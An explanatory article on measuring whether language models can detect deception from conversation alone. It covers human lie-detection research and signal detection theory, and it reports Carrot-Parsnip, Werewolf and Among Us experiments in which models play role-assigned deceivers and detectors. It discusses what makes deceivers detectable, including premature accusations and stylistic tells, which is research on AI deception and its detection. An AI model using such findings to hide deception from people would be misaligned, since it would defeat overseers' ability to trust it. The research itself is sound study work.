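# Testing whether language models can detect deception from conversation alone

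## What counts as detecting deception from conversation alone?

Deception detection means judging, from what people say and do, whether they are trying to make someone believe something false. Psychologists have measured how well humans do this since the 1940s, and researchers have more recently tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Typically, a model takes part in a conversation, or reads a record of one, in which at least one speaker has something to hide, and it must then say who. The model cannot see faces or hear voices, and it usually has nothing outside the conversation to check claims against. The player who must hide the deception is called the deceiver, and the player or judge who must spot it is called the detector.

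Many of these tests are social deduction games, in which an uninformed majority tries to identify a hidden, informed minority. The best known is Werewolf, also called Mafia. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play a version with eight players: four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer who secretly learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one player a night. At night the Werewolves choose someone to kill. By day the survivors argue about who the Werewolves are and vote on whom to exile. The Villagers' side wins once both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players. Other games, such as *Carrot-Parsnip*, drop the nights and special powers and keep only some discussion and one vote. Researchers like these games partly because a computer assigns the roles, so they have the ground truth,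 a record of who was in fact deceiving. Such a record is very hard to get for lies in ordinary life.

### Deception, falsehood, error and role

Deception means trying to make someone believe something one thinks is false. This can be done with a false statement, an omission or a misleading truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of a misleading truth. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true and would pass a fact-check, but it implies that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went out with him last night.

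A test of deception detection needs to count attempts to deceive, including those that fail. Psychologists often define deception this way. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of lying by language models, starts from a psychological definition of deception as a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not". Philosophers mostly treat "deceive" as a success verb, so that nobody has deceived anyone unless someone ends up with a false belief. Under that definition, an attempt that everybody saw through would not count as deception, and the test would leave out the detector's best results.

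Falsehood is different from deception. An actor who announces that he is the Prince of Denmark says something false and deceives nobody. A person can also lie by saying something true. In a Sartre story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is sure that this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there.

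A detector is most likely to fail on honest errors. Suppose a Villager misremembers and tells the group that Ben spoke first this morning, when Carla did. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that politicians, too, may believe things that are patently untrue. A detector that flagged every false statement would accuse both the Villager and these politicians of deception. Language models make many innocent mistakes, so such a detector would probably do a lot of damage in a game between models.

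Holding a deceptive role is also different from making deceptive statements. A Werewolf who says "let's hear from Eva before we vote" may not be deceiving anyone with that sentence, and players on the honest side often mislead each other. Agarwal and colleagues had every speaker privately label each of its own statements as deceptive or not. Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), the Seer 45 of 61 (74%), and ordinary Villagers, who had no secret identity to protect, 107 of 150 (71%). The exact rates deserve little weight, because these are the models' own labels under a broad definition that includes cautious omissions, and the paper's abstract gives different totals (7,320 statements, with Werewolves deceptive in 31% of turns). Still, identifying the Werewolf is a different task from identifying deceptive statements. A model could be good at one and bad at the other,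 and an elimination vote scores only the first.

It is also unclear what it means for a program to "take" something to be false. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether its output says it will trade on inside information, and the other whether its output says it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, the machine outputs that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deception, but nothing in the machine chose the concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov also distinguishes an objective that a prompt assigns to a character from the model's own objective, much like the difference between a person reading out a misleading script and the script's author.

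This last distinction matters little for detection. When the rules tell a model to hide its role, its text is still meant to create a false belief, so the detector's task is the same as if the model had chosen to deceive on its own. The distinction does matter when someone uses game results to estimate how often models would deceive unprompted. Winning as the hidden player also doesn't prove that the model deceived anyone, since the other players may just have been confused. To address this problem, Mirakhor (2026) built a benchmark on the video game Among Us in which models must report their current beliefs at fixed points in the players' meetings. These reports show whether any player was actually misled.

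### Where the evidence comes from

Suppose Ben is a Werewolf. Four kinds of evidence could expose him.

Suppose Ben is lying about his role in a game of Werewolf. The other players might notice a change in how he speaks, such as chatting freely until somebody mentions his name and then giving short, careful answers. He might also contradict himself or make a claim that others can check. For example, he says he has trusted Carla all along, but two turns ago he called her the likeliest Werewolf. The players can also look at his public actions, such as his vote on the first day to exile a player who later turned out to be the Seer. Finally, they can reason from incentives and plans. Ben has claimed for two nights to be the Seer, but he is still alive, even though the Werewolves have every reason to kill a real Seer.

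A conversational cue is any feature of what a speaker says, or how they say it, that changes the odds that they are deceiving. This includes both Ben's manner and his contradictions. Some psychologists use the word more narrowly. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) defines a cue as a specific behaviour that one can count or time, such as the number of details in a story. Demeanour is a group of cues that occur together, like seeming confident or friendly. Levine separates both from content, which is the meaning of what someone says, and from context, which is whatever a listener needs to know to understand it. Under these definitions, whether the details of an alibi fit with each other and with known facts is a matter of content, not a cue.

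Levine advises interviewers to ignore cues and demeanour and listen to content. Confident, friendly people with detailed stories are sometimes lying, and people with poor memories are often honest. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* also describes gaze and fidgeting as nearly worthless, but it describes verbal features, such as detail and consistency, as more informative. This is mildly encouraging for a detector that has only text, because text preserves those verbal features.

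In a test that consists only of conversation, the detector has to rely mostly on the players' manner and on contradictions in what they say. It has no earlier votes, night deaths or privately verified facts from a Seer to draw on, as it would in Werewolf. Contradictions can also be scarce if the players have nothing to discuss except each other, because no one needs an alibi and a claim can only contradict something said a few lines earlier. The detector can still reason a little about incentives, since everybody knows that the deceiver wants suspicion to fall on someone else.

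Such tests are meant to remove strategic planning, which is choosing present acts for their effect several moves later, given what others will do. A Werewolf is planning if he votes against his own partner on the first day so that the Villagers will trust him on the third. A Villager who notices that Ben has changed his story is reasoning without planning, since she has to remember both statements, see that they conflict, and consider whether Ben might simply have changed his mind. Researchers can score the two skills separately. The benchmark in *Beyond Survival* (2025), which consists of multiple-choice questions written from recordings of real games, has one category for strategic judgment and others for inferring roles and for reasoning about deception.

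Detecting deception can't be cleanly separated from strategy, because choosing whom to accuse involves both. Suppose five players talk and then hold a single vote, in which three votes eliminate someone. Carla suspects Ben. She can name him now and risk looking pushy, or wait to find out who else has doubts. Ben has to decide which player would make the most believable scapegoat. Both are considering how what they say now will affect the vote, which takes a little strategy. But unlike in Werewolf, the game ends after one vote, so nobody can save information for a later round or build up trust to use on day three.

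A fixed transcript is a recorded conversation that is the same for every model that reads it. A detector judging one needs no strategy, because no one in the conversation can react to its accusation. In live play, the models produce the conversation themselves and it differs in every run, so the detector's task always involves some strategy.

### How well people do

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) provides the standard figure for human lie detection, based on 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 short messages from 16 strangers, with a median length of 52 seconds. Usually half the messages were lies. The judges had no training and no polygraph, and on average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than one study in seven had an average above 60%, and the highest was 73%. People judged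 61% of the truths correctly but just under 48% of the lies.

Judgements made from written transcripts were not significantly worse than those made from sound recordings or video with sound, whereas judgements made from silent video were. Few comparisons involved transcripts, but they suggest that a judge loses little by having only the words.

People detect lies more accurately when they have better methods or more information. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) puts human accuracy at around 70% for judges who use evidence-based methods, such as strategic interviewing or systematically scoring a statement's content. Outside the laboratory, people catch lies by thinking about motives and plausibility and by checking facts, according to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021). The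 54% figure comes from strangers judging strangers with almost no context, conditions fairly close to those of a talk-only game. It is still a poor baseline for a model's score in such a game, because the detector knows that somebody is deceiving, can compare several speakers, and hears each of them more than once.

The most prominent explanation for why people miss so many lies is truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine. According to the theory, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and without a trigger they don't even consider that they might be hearing a lie. Levine once regarded this as lazy thinking but now thinks it is sensible. Most people are honest most of the time, and communication could hardly function if listeners stopped to doubt every sentence, though this trust also means that a well-placed lie usually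 works.

Levine's favourite illustration is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the deception, so Levine puts their accuracy near zero, far below 54%. Asking people to judge honesty is itself a trigger for suspicion, yet they still lean towards belief. Warning them that they may hear lies makes them better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, and the two changes roughly cancel out.

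Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with its main rival, the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people have no built-in default. They weigh the information they have in a roughly Bayesian way, and the best guess is usually "true" because most statements are true and most cues are weak. The two theories agree on many predictions. Announcing "one of you is a deceiver" in a game is a trigger for suspicion in Levine's theory, and it also changes the odds that a Bayesian would start from. A detector's trust in such a game therefore has to be measured, since there is little reason to assume that it will match people's trust in daily life.

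### Separating skill from readiness to accuse

Overall accuracy cannot measure the ability to detect deception, because it combines how well a detector distinguishes deceivers from honest speakers with how readily it accuses anyone. Separating the two requires both the hit rate, which is the share of deceivers the detector accuses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest speakers it accuses.

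Here are two invented judges, each of whom hears 100 deceivers and 100 honest speakers.

| | Deceivers accused | Honest speakers accused | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting judge | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Suspicious judge | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |

They have the same accuracy and behave nothing alike. The trusting judge lets most deceivers go. The suspicious judge accuses most of the innocent.

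Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, describes both with a simple picture. Every speaker gives the judge an impression of dishonesty, sometimes weak and sometimes strong. Impressions from deceivers and from honest speakers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the judge accuses whenever an impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

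d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84. For the trusting judge, d′ = z(0.4) − z(0.2) ≈ −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59. For the suspicious judge, d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.6) ≈ 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. The two judges are equally good at telling the groups apart, and a detector with no ability would have a d′ of 0.

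The two judges differ in their threshold, or response bias. A common measure of response bias is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is about +0.55 for the trusting judge, who has a truth bias (a tendency to call statements true whether or not they are), and −0.55 for the suspicious judge, who has a lie bias.

Bias matters more when deceivers are rare. Suppose 20 speakers in 100 are deceivers, the proportion in a five-player game with one deceiver, and both judges keep their hit and false-alarm rates. The trusting judge gets 72 right (8 deceivers and 64 honest speakers), while the suspicious judge gets 48. A judge who never accused anyone would get 80. So a score means little without its chance baseline, the score that a detector with no information would get under the same rules. The baseline is 50% for a lie-or-truth verdict on an even mix, and 25% for an innocent player who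 must pick one deceiver from four others.

For human judges, a hit rate of 47.55% and a false-alarm rate of 38.66% (truths judged to be lies) give a d′ of about 0.23, so the two bell curves almost coincide. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each group of judges, then averaged the results and got 0.24. Bias is about +0.17, a mild truth bias. Across the studies, judges who caught more lies tended to misjudge more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

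## Can models find the deceiver in a game that consists only of talk?

Carrot-Parsnip is about as small as a social deduction game can be, with a single vote and no nights or special powers. Its author published it under the name Bicuspid Valve on the forum LessWrong on 20 February 2026, according to GreaterWrong (2026), another site for reading that forum.

Bicuspid Valve built Carrot-Parsnip as a final project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering. The budget covered only cheap models, which got badly confused in more complicated games. These included Apple-Banana, an earlier design that was already very simple but required some planning. The cheap models seemed to understand the rules of Carrot-Parsnip, which costs two or three cents a game with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

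### How a game runs

A program picks one of the five players at random to be the Parsnip, and only that player knows who the Parsnip is. The other four are Carrots. In each of three discussion rounds, every player sends one message to the whole group. The program shuffles the speaking order each round, except that whoever spoke last in one round can't speak first in the next. After these fifteen messages, each player votes to eliminate someone, possibly themselves. A player with three or more votes is out. The Carrots win if the Parsnip is eliminated. The Parsnip wins if a Carrot is eliminated or nobody gets three votes.

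Suppose Ben is the Parsnip, and Ana, Carla, Dan and Eva are Carrots. All five will probably say that they are Carrots, and Ben's message can be word for word the same as Eva's. If Ana and Carla vote for Ben, Dan votes for Eva, and Eva and Ben vote for Dan, then Ben and Dan tie with two votes each. Nobody goes out, so Ben wins even though two of the four Carrots identified him.

Under these rules, the Carrots are certain to lose if they eliminate nobody, but have a one in five chance of winning if they eliminate a player at random. A suspicious group therefore does better than a trusting one, even if it is no better at telling deceivers from honest players. Every game also contains a deceiver, so the win rate doesn't measure how often a model would accuse someone when every player is honest. Bicuspid Valve later tested this with a version that had five Carrots and no Parsnip.

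In early tests, the models tended to suspect, and eventually eliminate, whoever came last in the first round of discussion, because that player hadn't said anything yet. Bicuspid Valve seems to have fixed this by forbidding players to reason about anyone who had not yet had a turn. The habit could not have inflated the score, because the speaking order is random and unrelated to who the Parsnip is, but it would have made the eliminations more random and hidden whatever skill the models had.

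### What guessing would score

A single Carrot guessing at random has a 25% chance of naming the Parsnip. The group's chance is different and depends on whether the players guess separately or together.

Suppose each player votes at random for one of the four others. The Parsnip never votes for itself, so it goes out only if at least three of the four Carrots happen to choose it:

P(exactly three Carrots choose the Parsnip) = 4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) = 12/256

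P(all four choose the Parsnip) = (1/4)⁴ = 1/256

If each player votes at random for one of the others, the Parsnip has a 13/256 (5.1%) chance of being eliminated. Each Carrot has the same chance, so random voting eliminates someone in about a quarter of games (65/256). If players can also vote for themselves, the Parsnip's chance rises only to 5.8%.

Language models, by contrast, usually agree on someone to eliminate after three rounds of talk. GPT-4o mini, playing against copies of itself, eliminated someone in 229 of 250 games (92%). Models follow each other's accusations in other games too. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran ten models through 22 games, two of which, Survivor and Dead Last, depend on open alliances. Once a player in those two games had called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with 24% by chance.

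A group can unite behind an accusation like this with no idea who the Parsnip is. If the group always eliminates someone and effectively chooses at random, it eliminates the Parsnip in 20% of games. This baseline is more realistic than 5.1% and much harder to beat, since a model could beat 5.1% just by agreeing with the other players.

If anything, 20% is a little too demanding, because it treats the Parsnip's own vote as random. The Parsnip knows its own role and can add its vote to whichever Carrot is closest to elimination. In the extreme case, the four Carrots vote at random and the Parsnip sees their votes before casting its own. A Carrot is then eliminated in 148 of 256 games and the Parsnip in 13, so the Parsnip accounts for 8% of eliminations. Real Parsnips have to guess from the discussion how the Carrots will vote, but they should still be able to push the figure somewhat below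 20%.

### GPT-4o mini against itself

Bicuspid Valve first ran 250 games in which GPT-4o mini played all five parts. The group eliminated the Parsnip in 63 games (25.2%), a Carrot in 166 (66.4%) and nobody in 21 (8.4%).

If the true rate were 20%, 63 or more correct eliminations would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time. This comparison counts the 21 undecided games as failures, but the 20% baseline assumes that the group always eliminates someone. Bicuspid Valve notes that the baseline should arguably be lower for this reason. A group that eliminated a random player in 92% of games would remove the Parsnip in about 18% of all games.

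Another way to deal with the undecided games is to leave them out. The Parsnip was the victim in 63 of the 229 eliminations, or 27.5%, and a result at least that good would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004). This assumes that an uninformed group, when it eliminates someone, is equally likely to eliminate any of the five players, and that the undecided games were not unusual. The second assumption could be wrong, because groups may have tended to split when they were about to eliminate a Carrot, in which case leaving those games out would make the model look better than it is. But even if all 21 undecided groups had been about to eliminate a Carrot, the result would only return to 63 out of 250. Both calculations also treat the games as independent, which is reasonable because nothing carries over from one game to the next.

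GPT-4o mini probably does slightly better than guessing. The 95% confidence interval around 27.5% runs from about 22% to 34%. A group would reach 27.5% if it identified the Parsnip with certainty in about one elimination out of eleven and picked at random in the rest.

The result can also be compared with human lie detection by treating the group as a single judge who removes whichever of the five players seems most dishonest. A judge with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3 would be right 27.5% of the time. Bond and DePaulo's average for people judging strangers was 0.24. The comparison is rough, since a voting group isn't one judge and the liars were very different, but in both cases honest and dishonest speakers are very hard to tell apart.

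Self-play also can't show whether the Carrots were good at detecting deception or the Parsnip was bad at deceiving. Bicuspid Valve mentions that GPT-4o mini may have some weak ability to notice when a copy of itself is deceiving, or may be a poor deceiver even when deceiving should be extremely easy. Distinguishing between these explanations requires games in which different Carrots face the same Parsnips.

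### Five models against each other

Bicuspid Valve next ran a tournament of 250 games among five cheap models: xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral's Ministral 8B, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 and GPT-4o mini. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. In each game, one model played all four Carrots and one played the Parsnip. Each model played ten games as the Carrots against each of the five models as the Parsnip, including itself.

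The original results table seems to have its headings for Carrot wins and Parsnip wins swapped. Under those headings, Grok won 32 of its 50 games as the Carrots, the same as Ministral and fewer than Llama. Yet Bicuspid Valve writes that Grok was much better than the others as the Carrots and not significantly better as the Parsnip, which fits only if the columns are swapped. GPT-4o mini's Carrots had won 25% of their games in self-play, which is also much closer to their 26% with the headings swapped than to their 62% with the original headings. The table below therefore swaps the headings. Its last column gives the probability that a group eliminating a random player every time would win at least as many games as the Carrots did.

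| Model | Won as the Carrots | Won as the Parsnip | Probability of the Carrots' result by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 of 50 (78%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | below 0.001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 of 50 (32%) | 38 of 50 (76%) | 0.03 |
| Ministral 8B | 13 of 50 (26%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 50 (26%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0.42 |

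Grok did far better than the other four models. Under the single-judge assumption, its 78% corresponds to a d′ of about 2, several times that of GPT-4o mini. All five models faced the same set of Parsnips, so Grok's lead must come from how its Carrots played and voted.

This doesn't show that Grok is that much better at noticing deception. In 40 of its 50 games, the Parsnip was the only player running on a different model, and Grok may have detected that difference rather than the deception. GPT-4o mini had the same opportunity but seems to have made little use of it. Its Carrots won 26% of their tournament games, where the Parsnip usually ran on a different model, and 25% of their self-play games, where all five players ran on the same model.

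The results for the other models only partly support Bicuspid Valve's conclusion that most of them have some ability to find the Parsnip. Luck could easily explain the individual results of Ministral, GPT-4o mini and Haiku, but fifty games are too few to show that a model lacks the ability. A model whose true win rate was 27% would reach the usual 5% significance level in only about a quarter of such runs. Together, the four models other than Grok won 53 of 200 games (26.5%), and random elimination would produce at least that many wins with a probability of about 0.016. This suggests a small average edge, much like the one in the self-play run, but the pooled result can't show which of the four models have it.

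A low score can also mean indecision. The tournament results don't separate games in which the group eliminated a Carrot from games in which nobody got three votes, so Haiku's Carrots might have suspected the right player fairly often but failed to agree.

No model won 80% of its games as the Parsnip, the rate expected if the group always eliminated someone at random. Much of the shortfall came from games against Grok's Carrots, in which Parsnips won 11 out of 50 (22%). Against the other four models' Carrots, Parsnips won 147 out of 200 (73.5%).

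### GPT-4o mini in other games

He and colleagues included GPT-4o mini among the ten models they tested, which provides an outside check on its small edge. In five of six games with hidden roles, they counted how often players on the majority side voted for a hidden opponent. In the sixth, Resistance, players don't vote against a named person, so they counted how often the model, as leader, proposed a team with no saboteur.

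| Game | What can expose the hidden player, besides manner | GPT-4o mini | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover | describes a different word from the majority's | 84% | 33–44% |
| Werewolves | the Seer's findings and earlier votes | 67% | 42% |
| Resistance | results of missions and votes on teams | 47% | 18–26% |
| Spyfall | doesn't know the location that the others share | 44% | 36–39% |
| Chameleon | doesn't know the secret word | 29% | 25% |
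| Insider | already knows the word that the others must guess | 20% | 25% |

GPT-4o mini was reliably above chance in Undercover, Werewolves and Resistance, but not in the other three games. Its best result, in Undercover, has little to do with deception, because players aren't told which side they are on. A player can give themselves away by honestly describing a telescope while everyone else describes a microscope. In Werewolves and Resistance, the model could use facts of a kind that are never available in Carrot.

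Chameleon is the closest of the six to Carrot-Parsnip. Its five players, one of them hidden, each get a single turn of discussion before the vote. GPT-4o mini's 29% there is at most weak evidence against the Carrot-Parsnip result, because the model played only 27 games on the majority side, too few to detect an edge of a few percentage points. He and colleagues warn that failing to beat chance reliably does not show that a model plays at chance.

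They also tested how much discussion matters by replaying 270 games of Werewolves without it. Across all ten models, ordinary Villagers had cast 53% of their votes against a Werewolf when they could talk. Without discussion, this fell to 40%, close to the 41% expected from random voting, and the Werewolves' share of wins rose from 56% to 73%.

Removing discussion also removes the models' chance to reason in writing before they vote, which might have been what hurt the Villagers. To test this, He and colleagues ran another version in which each player wrote out its reasoning privately instead of speaking. The Werewolves still won 69% of the time, so the Villagers' benefit from discussion had come mostly from what others said.

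However, they also heard the Seer announce whom it had inspected, and a Villager can vote on that without detecting any deception. Carrot-Parsnip has no Seer, so if the Carrots do better than guessing, the information must have come from how the five players talked.

### Why Parsnips get caught

Bicuspid Valve's explanation, based on reading what the post calls a reasonable sample of the transcripts, is that Parsnips are slightly too quick to cast suspicion on others. They correctly reason that they are more likely to survive if the group focuses on someone else, but they don't account for how suspicious it looks to accuse someone without good evidence. A Carrot has no information at the start of the game, so it has no grounds for accusing anybody.

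This is plausible, but it rests only on reading the transcripts. Bicuspid Valve does not report how often Parsnips made the first accusation, which they would do in one game out of five if they behaved like everyone else. It also does not report how often Carrots who accused someone early were eliminated. If that happened as often as it did to Parsnips who accused early, the models were punishing a habit that is more common among Parsnips, and a Parsnip could avoid elimination just by waiting to accuse anyone.

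A rule change provides a little more support. Under the original rules, a Parsnip wins if nobody is eliminated, so it doesn't need to get a Carrot eliminated. Bicuspid Valve tried making that outcome a draw. In informal tests with the weaker models, Parsnips then seemed to try harder to frame a Carrot, and were eliminated more often.

*SocialGym* comes closest to an experiment, though unintentionally. GPT-5 mini wrote a strategy guide for Werewolves from the rules alone and revised it twice without playing. The guide recommended "probe votes", announcing a vote against someone early on to see who would defend them. When the Werewolves had this guide, both called probe votes on the first day in 95% of games. The Villagers, who had no guide, put 82% of their votes on Werewolves, up from 68% in ordinary play, and the Werewolves' win rate fell from 37% to 18%.

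We would expect this result if premature accusations give hidden players away. But the guide also contained other advice, and two Werewolves may have exposed each other by making the same unusual move on the same day. The Villagers also did worse when they had the guide instead. Only 48% of their votes went to a Werewolf, and their win rate fell from 63% to 40%. This may be because an early accusation is a useful clue only when honest players rarely make one.

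Bicuspid Valve expected smarter models to avoid this mistake and perhaps make subtler ones that other smart models could notice. In a few later games, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the Parsnip against Grok, the best detector in the tournament, and Grok never caught it.

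## Are the models detecting deception, or something that accompanies it?

A group can vote out the Parsnip more often than chance without noticing any deception. It may be voting out the one player that runs on a different model, as Grok could have done in most of its games as the Carrots. The score also depends on how well the Parsnip hides. Players may also be reacting to silence, or to each other's accusations, rather than to anything the Parsnip did.

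### An outsider among four copies

To find out whether Grok was just voting out the outsider, Bicuspid Valve wrote a second version of Carrot-Parsnip in which all five players are Carrots. They win if they eliminate nobody and lose otherwise. If they trust each other, they can win easily by all voting for themselves.

Bicuspid Valve then ran 100 games with four copies of Grok and one Claude Haiku 3. Half used the original rules, with Haiku always the Parsnip. The other half used the all-Carrot version, so Haiku was honest. The players knew that the two versions were equally likely, but only a Parsnip could tell from its role which one it was in. The Groks therefore had the same information in both versions. If they were reacting only to Haiku's unfamiliar style, they should have eliminated it equally often in both.

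| | Group eliminated Haiku | Group eliminated a Grok | Group eliminated nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku was the Parsnip | 23 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Haiku was a Carrot | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

Each row adds up to only 49 games, and Bicuspid Valve doesn't explain the missing two.

We can treat the group as a single judge of Haiku. A hit is eliminating Haiku when it is the Parsnip, and a false alarm is eliminating it when it is a Carrot:

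d′ = z(23/50) − z(5/50) ≈ −0.10 + 1.28 = 1.18

c = −½ [z(23/50) + z(5/50)] ≈ +0.69

If Haiku's role made no difference, a gap this large would be very unlikely (p ≈ 0.0001 on Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples). The 95% confidence interval for d′ is wide, roughly 0.6 to 1.8. The missing games would change the result little. In the worst case, where the group eliminated an honest Haiku in one of them, d′ would still be 1.07 (p ≈ 0.0003).

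The positive c means the Groks were reluctant to accuse, probably because of the rules. In the original game, the Carrots always lose if they eliminate nobody, so they might as well guess. Here, eliminating Haiku is better than eliminating nobody only if Haiku is more likely to be the Parsnip than the game is to have no Parsnip. This may largely explain why the Groks caught Haiku in only 46% of games, after winning 78% of their tournament games.

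The Groks did mostly eliminate the outsider, though. All five of their mistaken eliminations in the all-Carrot version removed Haiku, which would happen by chance once in 3,125 times. Across both versions, 28 of 30 eliminations removed Haiku. When Haiku was the Parsnip, the main change was that the group eliminated someone much more often (in 25 games, against 5). So something may have triggered the Groks to eliminate a player, and they may then have chosen Haiku because it wrote differently. But the trigger still had to come from Haiku's messages, since nothing else differed systematically between the two versions.

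The results therefore rule out the simplest version of the outsider explanation, at least for this pair of models. Grok's games against Claude Sonnet 4.5 also count against it, because Sonnet was also the only player that wasn't Grok in those games, and Grok never caught it.

It is less clear that Grok recognised deception itself. A Parsnip has a different goal from a Carrot and knows something that the Carrots don't, so it may behave differently in ways that have little to do with lying. Haiku might have written longer messages as the Parsnip, for instance, or been slower to agree that everyone should vote for themselves. Grok could have reacted to such a difference without working out that Haiku was hiding anything. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf in Chinese, deals with a related problem by restricting which roles it compares and adjusting for model and text length.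 Whether Grok recognised deception or only reacted to Haiku's habits matters a lot for predicting whether it would catch a deceiver without those habits, though it hardly matters for catching Haiku.

### Skilled detectors and clumsy deceivers

Grok won 78% of its games against one set of Parsnips and none against Sonnet. A win rate is a joint product of the detector and the deceiver, which we can write as a simple model:

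log-odds that detector *i* catches deceiver *j* = a + sᵢ − hⱼ

Here sᵢ is the detector's skill, hⱼ is the deceiver's skill at hiding, and *a* depends on the rules. Lowering h raises the result exactly as much as raising s by the same amount. Self-play can't separate the two because it only measures s − h, however many games are played.

Research on people suggests that success in detecting deception can depend more on the deceiver than on the judge. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises a second analysis by Bond and DePaulo, covering 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers. Some speakers were consistently easier to read than others, with an internal consistency of 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The figure for judges' accuracy was only 0.13, so a judge who did well on some messages was hardly more likely to do well on the rest. Law and colleagues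 also ran two studies, one with English-speaking judges who couldn't understand the German speakers they were judging, and one with German-speaking judges. Neither study found reliable differences in judges' ability.

This may not hold for language models. In the Carrot-Parsnip tournament, the models' win rates varied more when they played as the Carrots than as the Parsnip, but only because of Grok.

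Researchers sometimes use a detector's accuracy to measure how good the deceiver is. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo read records of Mafia games and name the mafia players. It was less accurate on 35 games between copies of GPT-4o than on games between people, which Kao took as a sign that GPT-4o deceived better than people did. That may be right, but the honest players were also copies of GPT-4o, and GPT-4 Turbo might find it harder to tell copies of one model apart.

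*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) shows that win rates can be badly misleading. In the Among Us benchmark, win-based ratings correlated strongly with how accurately models identified impostors (0.81 across 20 models) but only weakly with how well impostors lowered suspicion of themselves (0.22). When models played against copies of themselves, impostors for each of the 21 models tested left meetings under more suspicion, on average, than when they entered. Impostors still won about a quarter of those games, largely by killing efficiently and surviving.

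Suspicion could rise because the impostors are clumsy, which is the obvious explanation, or because the listeners are sharp. Mirakhor's software also flags some contradictions to the listeners, which may make even a good liar seem clumsy.

Agarwal and colleagues make a related criticism, that earlier game benchmarks report wins and eliminations but not which lies the other players caught.

In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) measured separately how well people detect lies and how detectable their own lies are. Fifty-one adults first filled in a survey of their opinions. In groups of five or six, they then took turns giving a true or false opinion for about 20 seconds while the others judged it. There were £50 prizes for the most believable speaker and the most accurate judge. Wright and colleagues calculated d′ twice for each person, from the verdicts they gave and from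 the verdicts they received. The averages were 0.24 for judging and 0.27 for how detectable people's lies were.

The second d′ compares each speaker's lies with the same speaker's truths. Someone who always sounds shifty will attract many accusations, but this alone doesn't make their lies detectable. The all-Carrot control does the same thing for Haiku, and nobody has done it for the other Parsnips in the tournament. (Wright and colleagues' text describes a negative c as a truth bias, but under their own formula, which is the one used here, it is a lie bias.)

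### Suspicion of players who have not spoken

In early tests of Carrot-Parsnip, the habit of suspecting anyone still waiting for a first turn could only pull the score towards chance, and it is easy to work out by how much. If a share *q* of eliminations fall on the last speaker regardless of role, and the group is right with probability *p* in the rest, it is right overall with probability

0.2q + (1 − q)p

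A group that could find the Parsnip 35% of the time would drop to 27.5% if it wasted half its eliminations in this way.

Bicuspid Valve's ban on reasoning about such players seemed to work, but a model could obey the ban in its written reasoning and still vote as it did before. This would be easy to check by counting how often the player in each speaking position is eliminated. If speaking order had no effect, the player who spoke last in the first round would account for about 50 of 250 eliminations, and a count below 38 or above 62 would suggest that order still matters. Bicuspid Valve doesn't report these counts. Another fix would be to have all five players write their first message before seeing anyone else's, so that nobody is conspicuously silent.

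Speaking order can have quite a small effect. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu randomised the order in 90,720 games where three players described one word and the fourth described a related word. Speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chances by about 1.1 percentage points. Those players had descriptions to compare, whereas the first speakers in Carrot-Parsnip have almost no evidence to use. A player's name, or speaking last, could also influence a vote.

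Silence is harder to control for when players choose when to speak. In *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026), players bid for the next turn and the highest bidder speaks. A player may be quiet because of their role, so a model's habit of suspecting quiet players could raise or lower its score. Randomising the seats wouldn't remove this effect.

### Following the accuser

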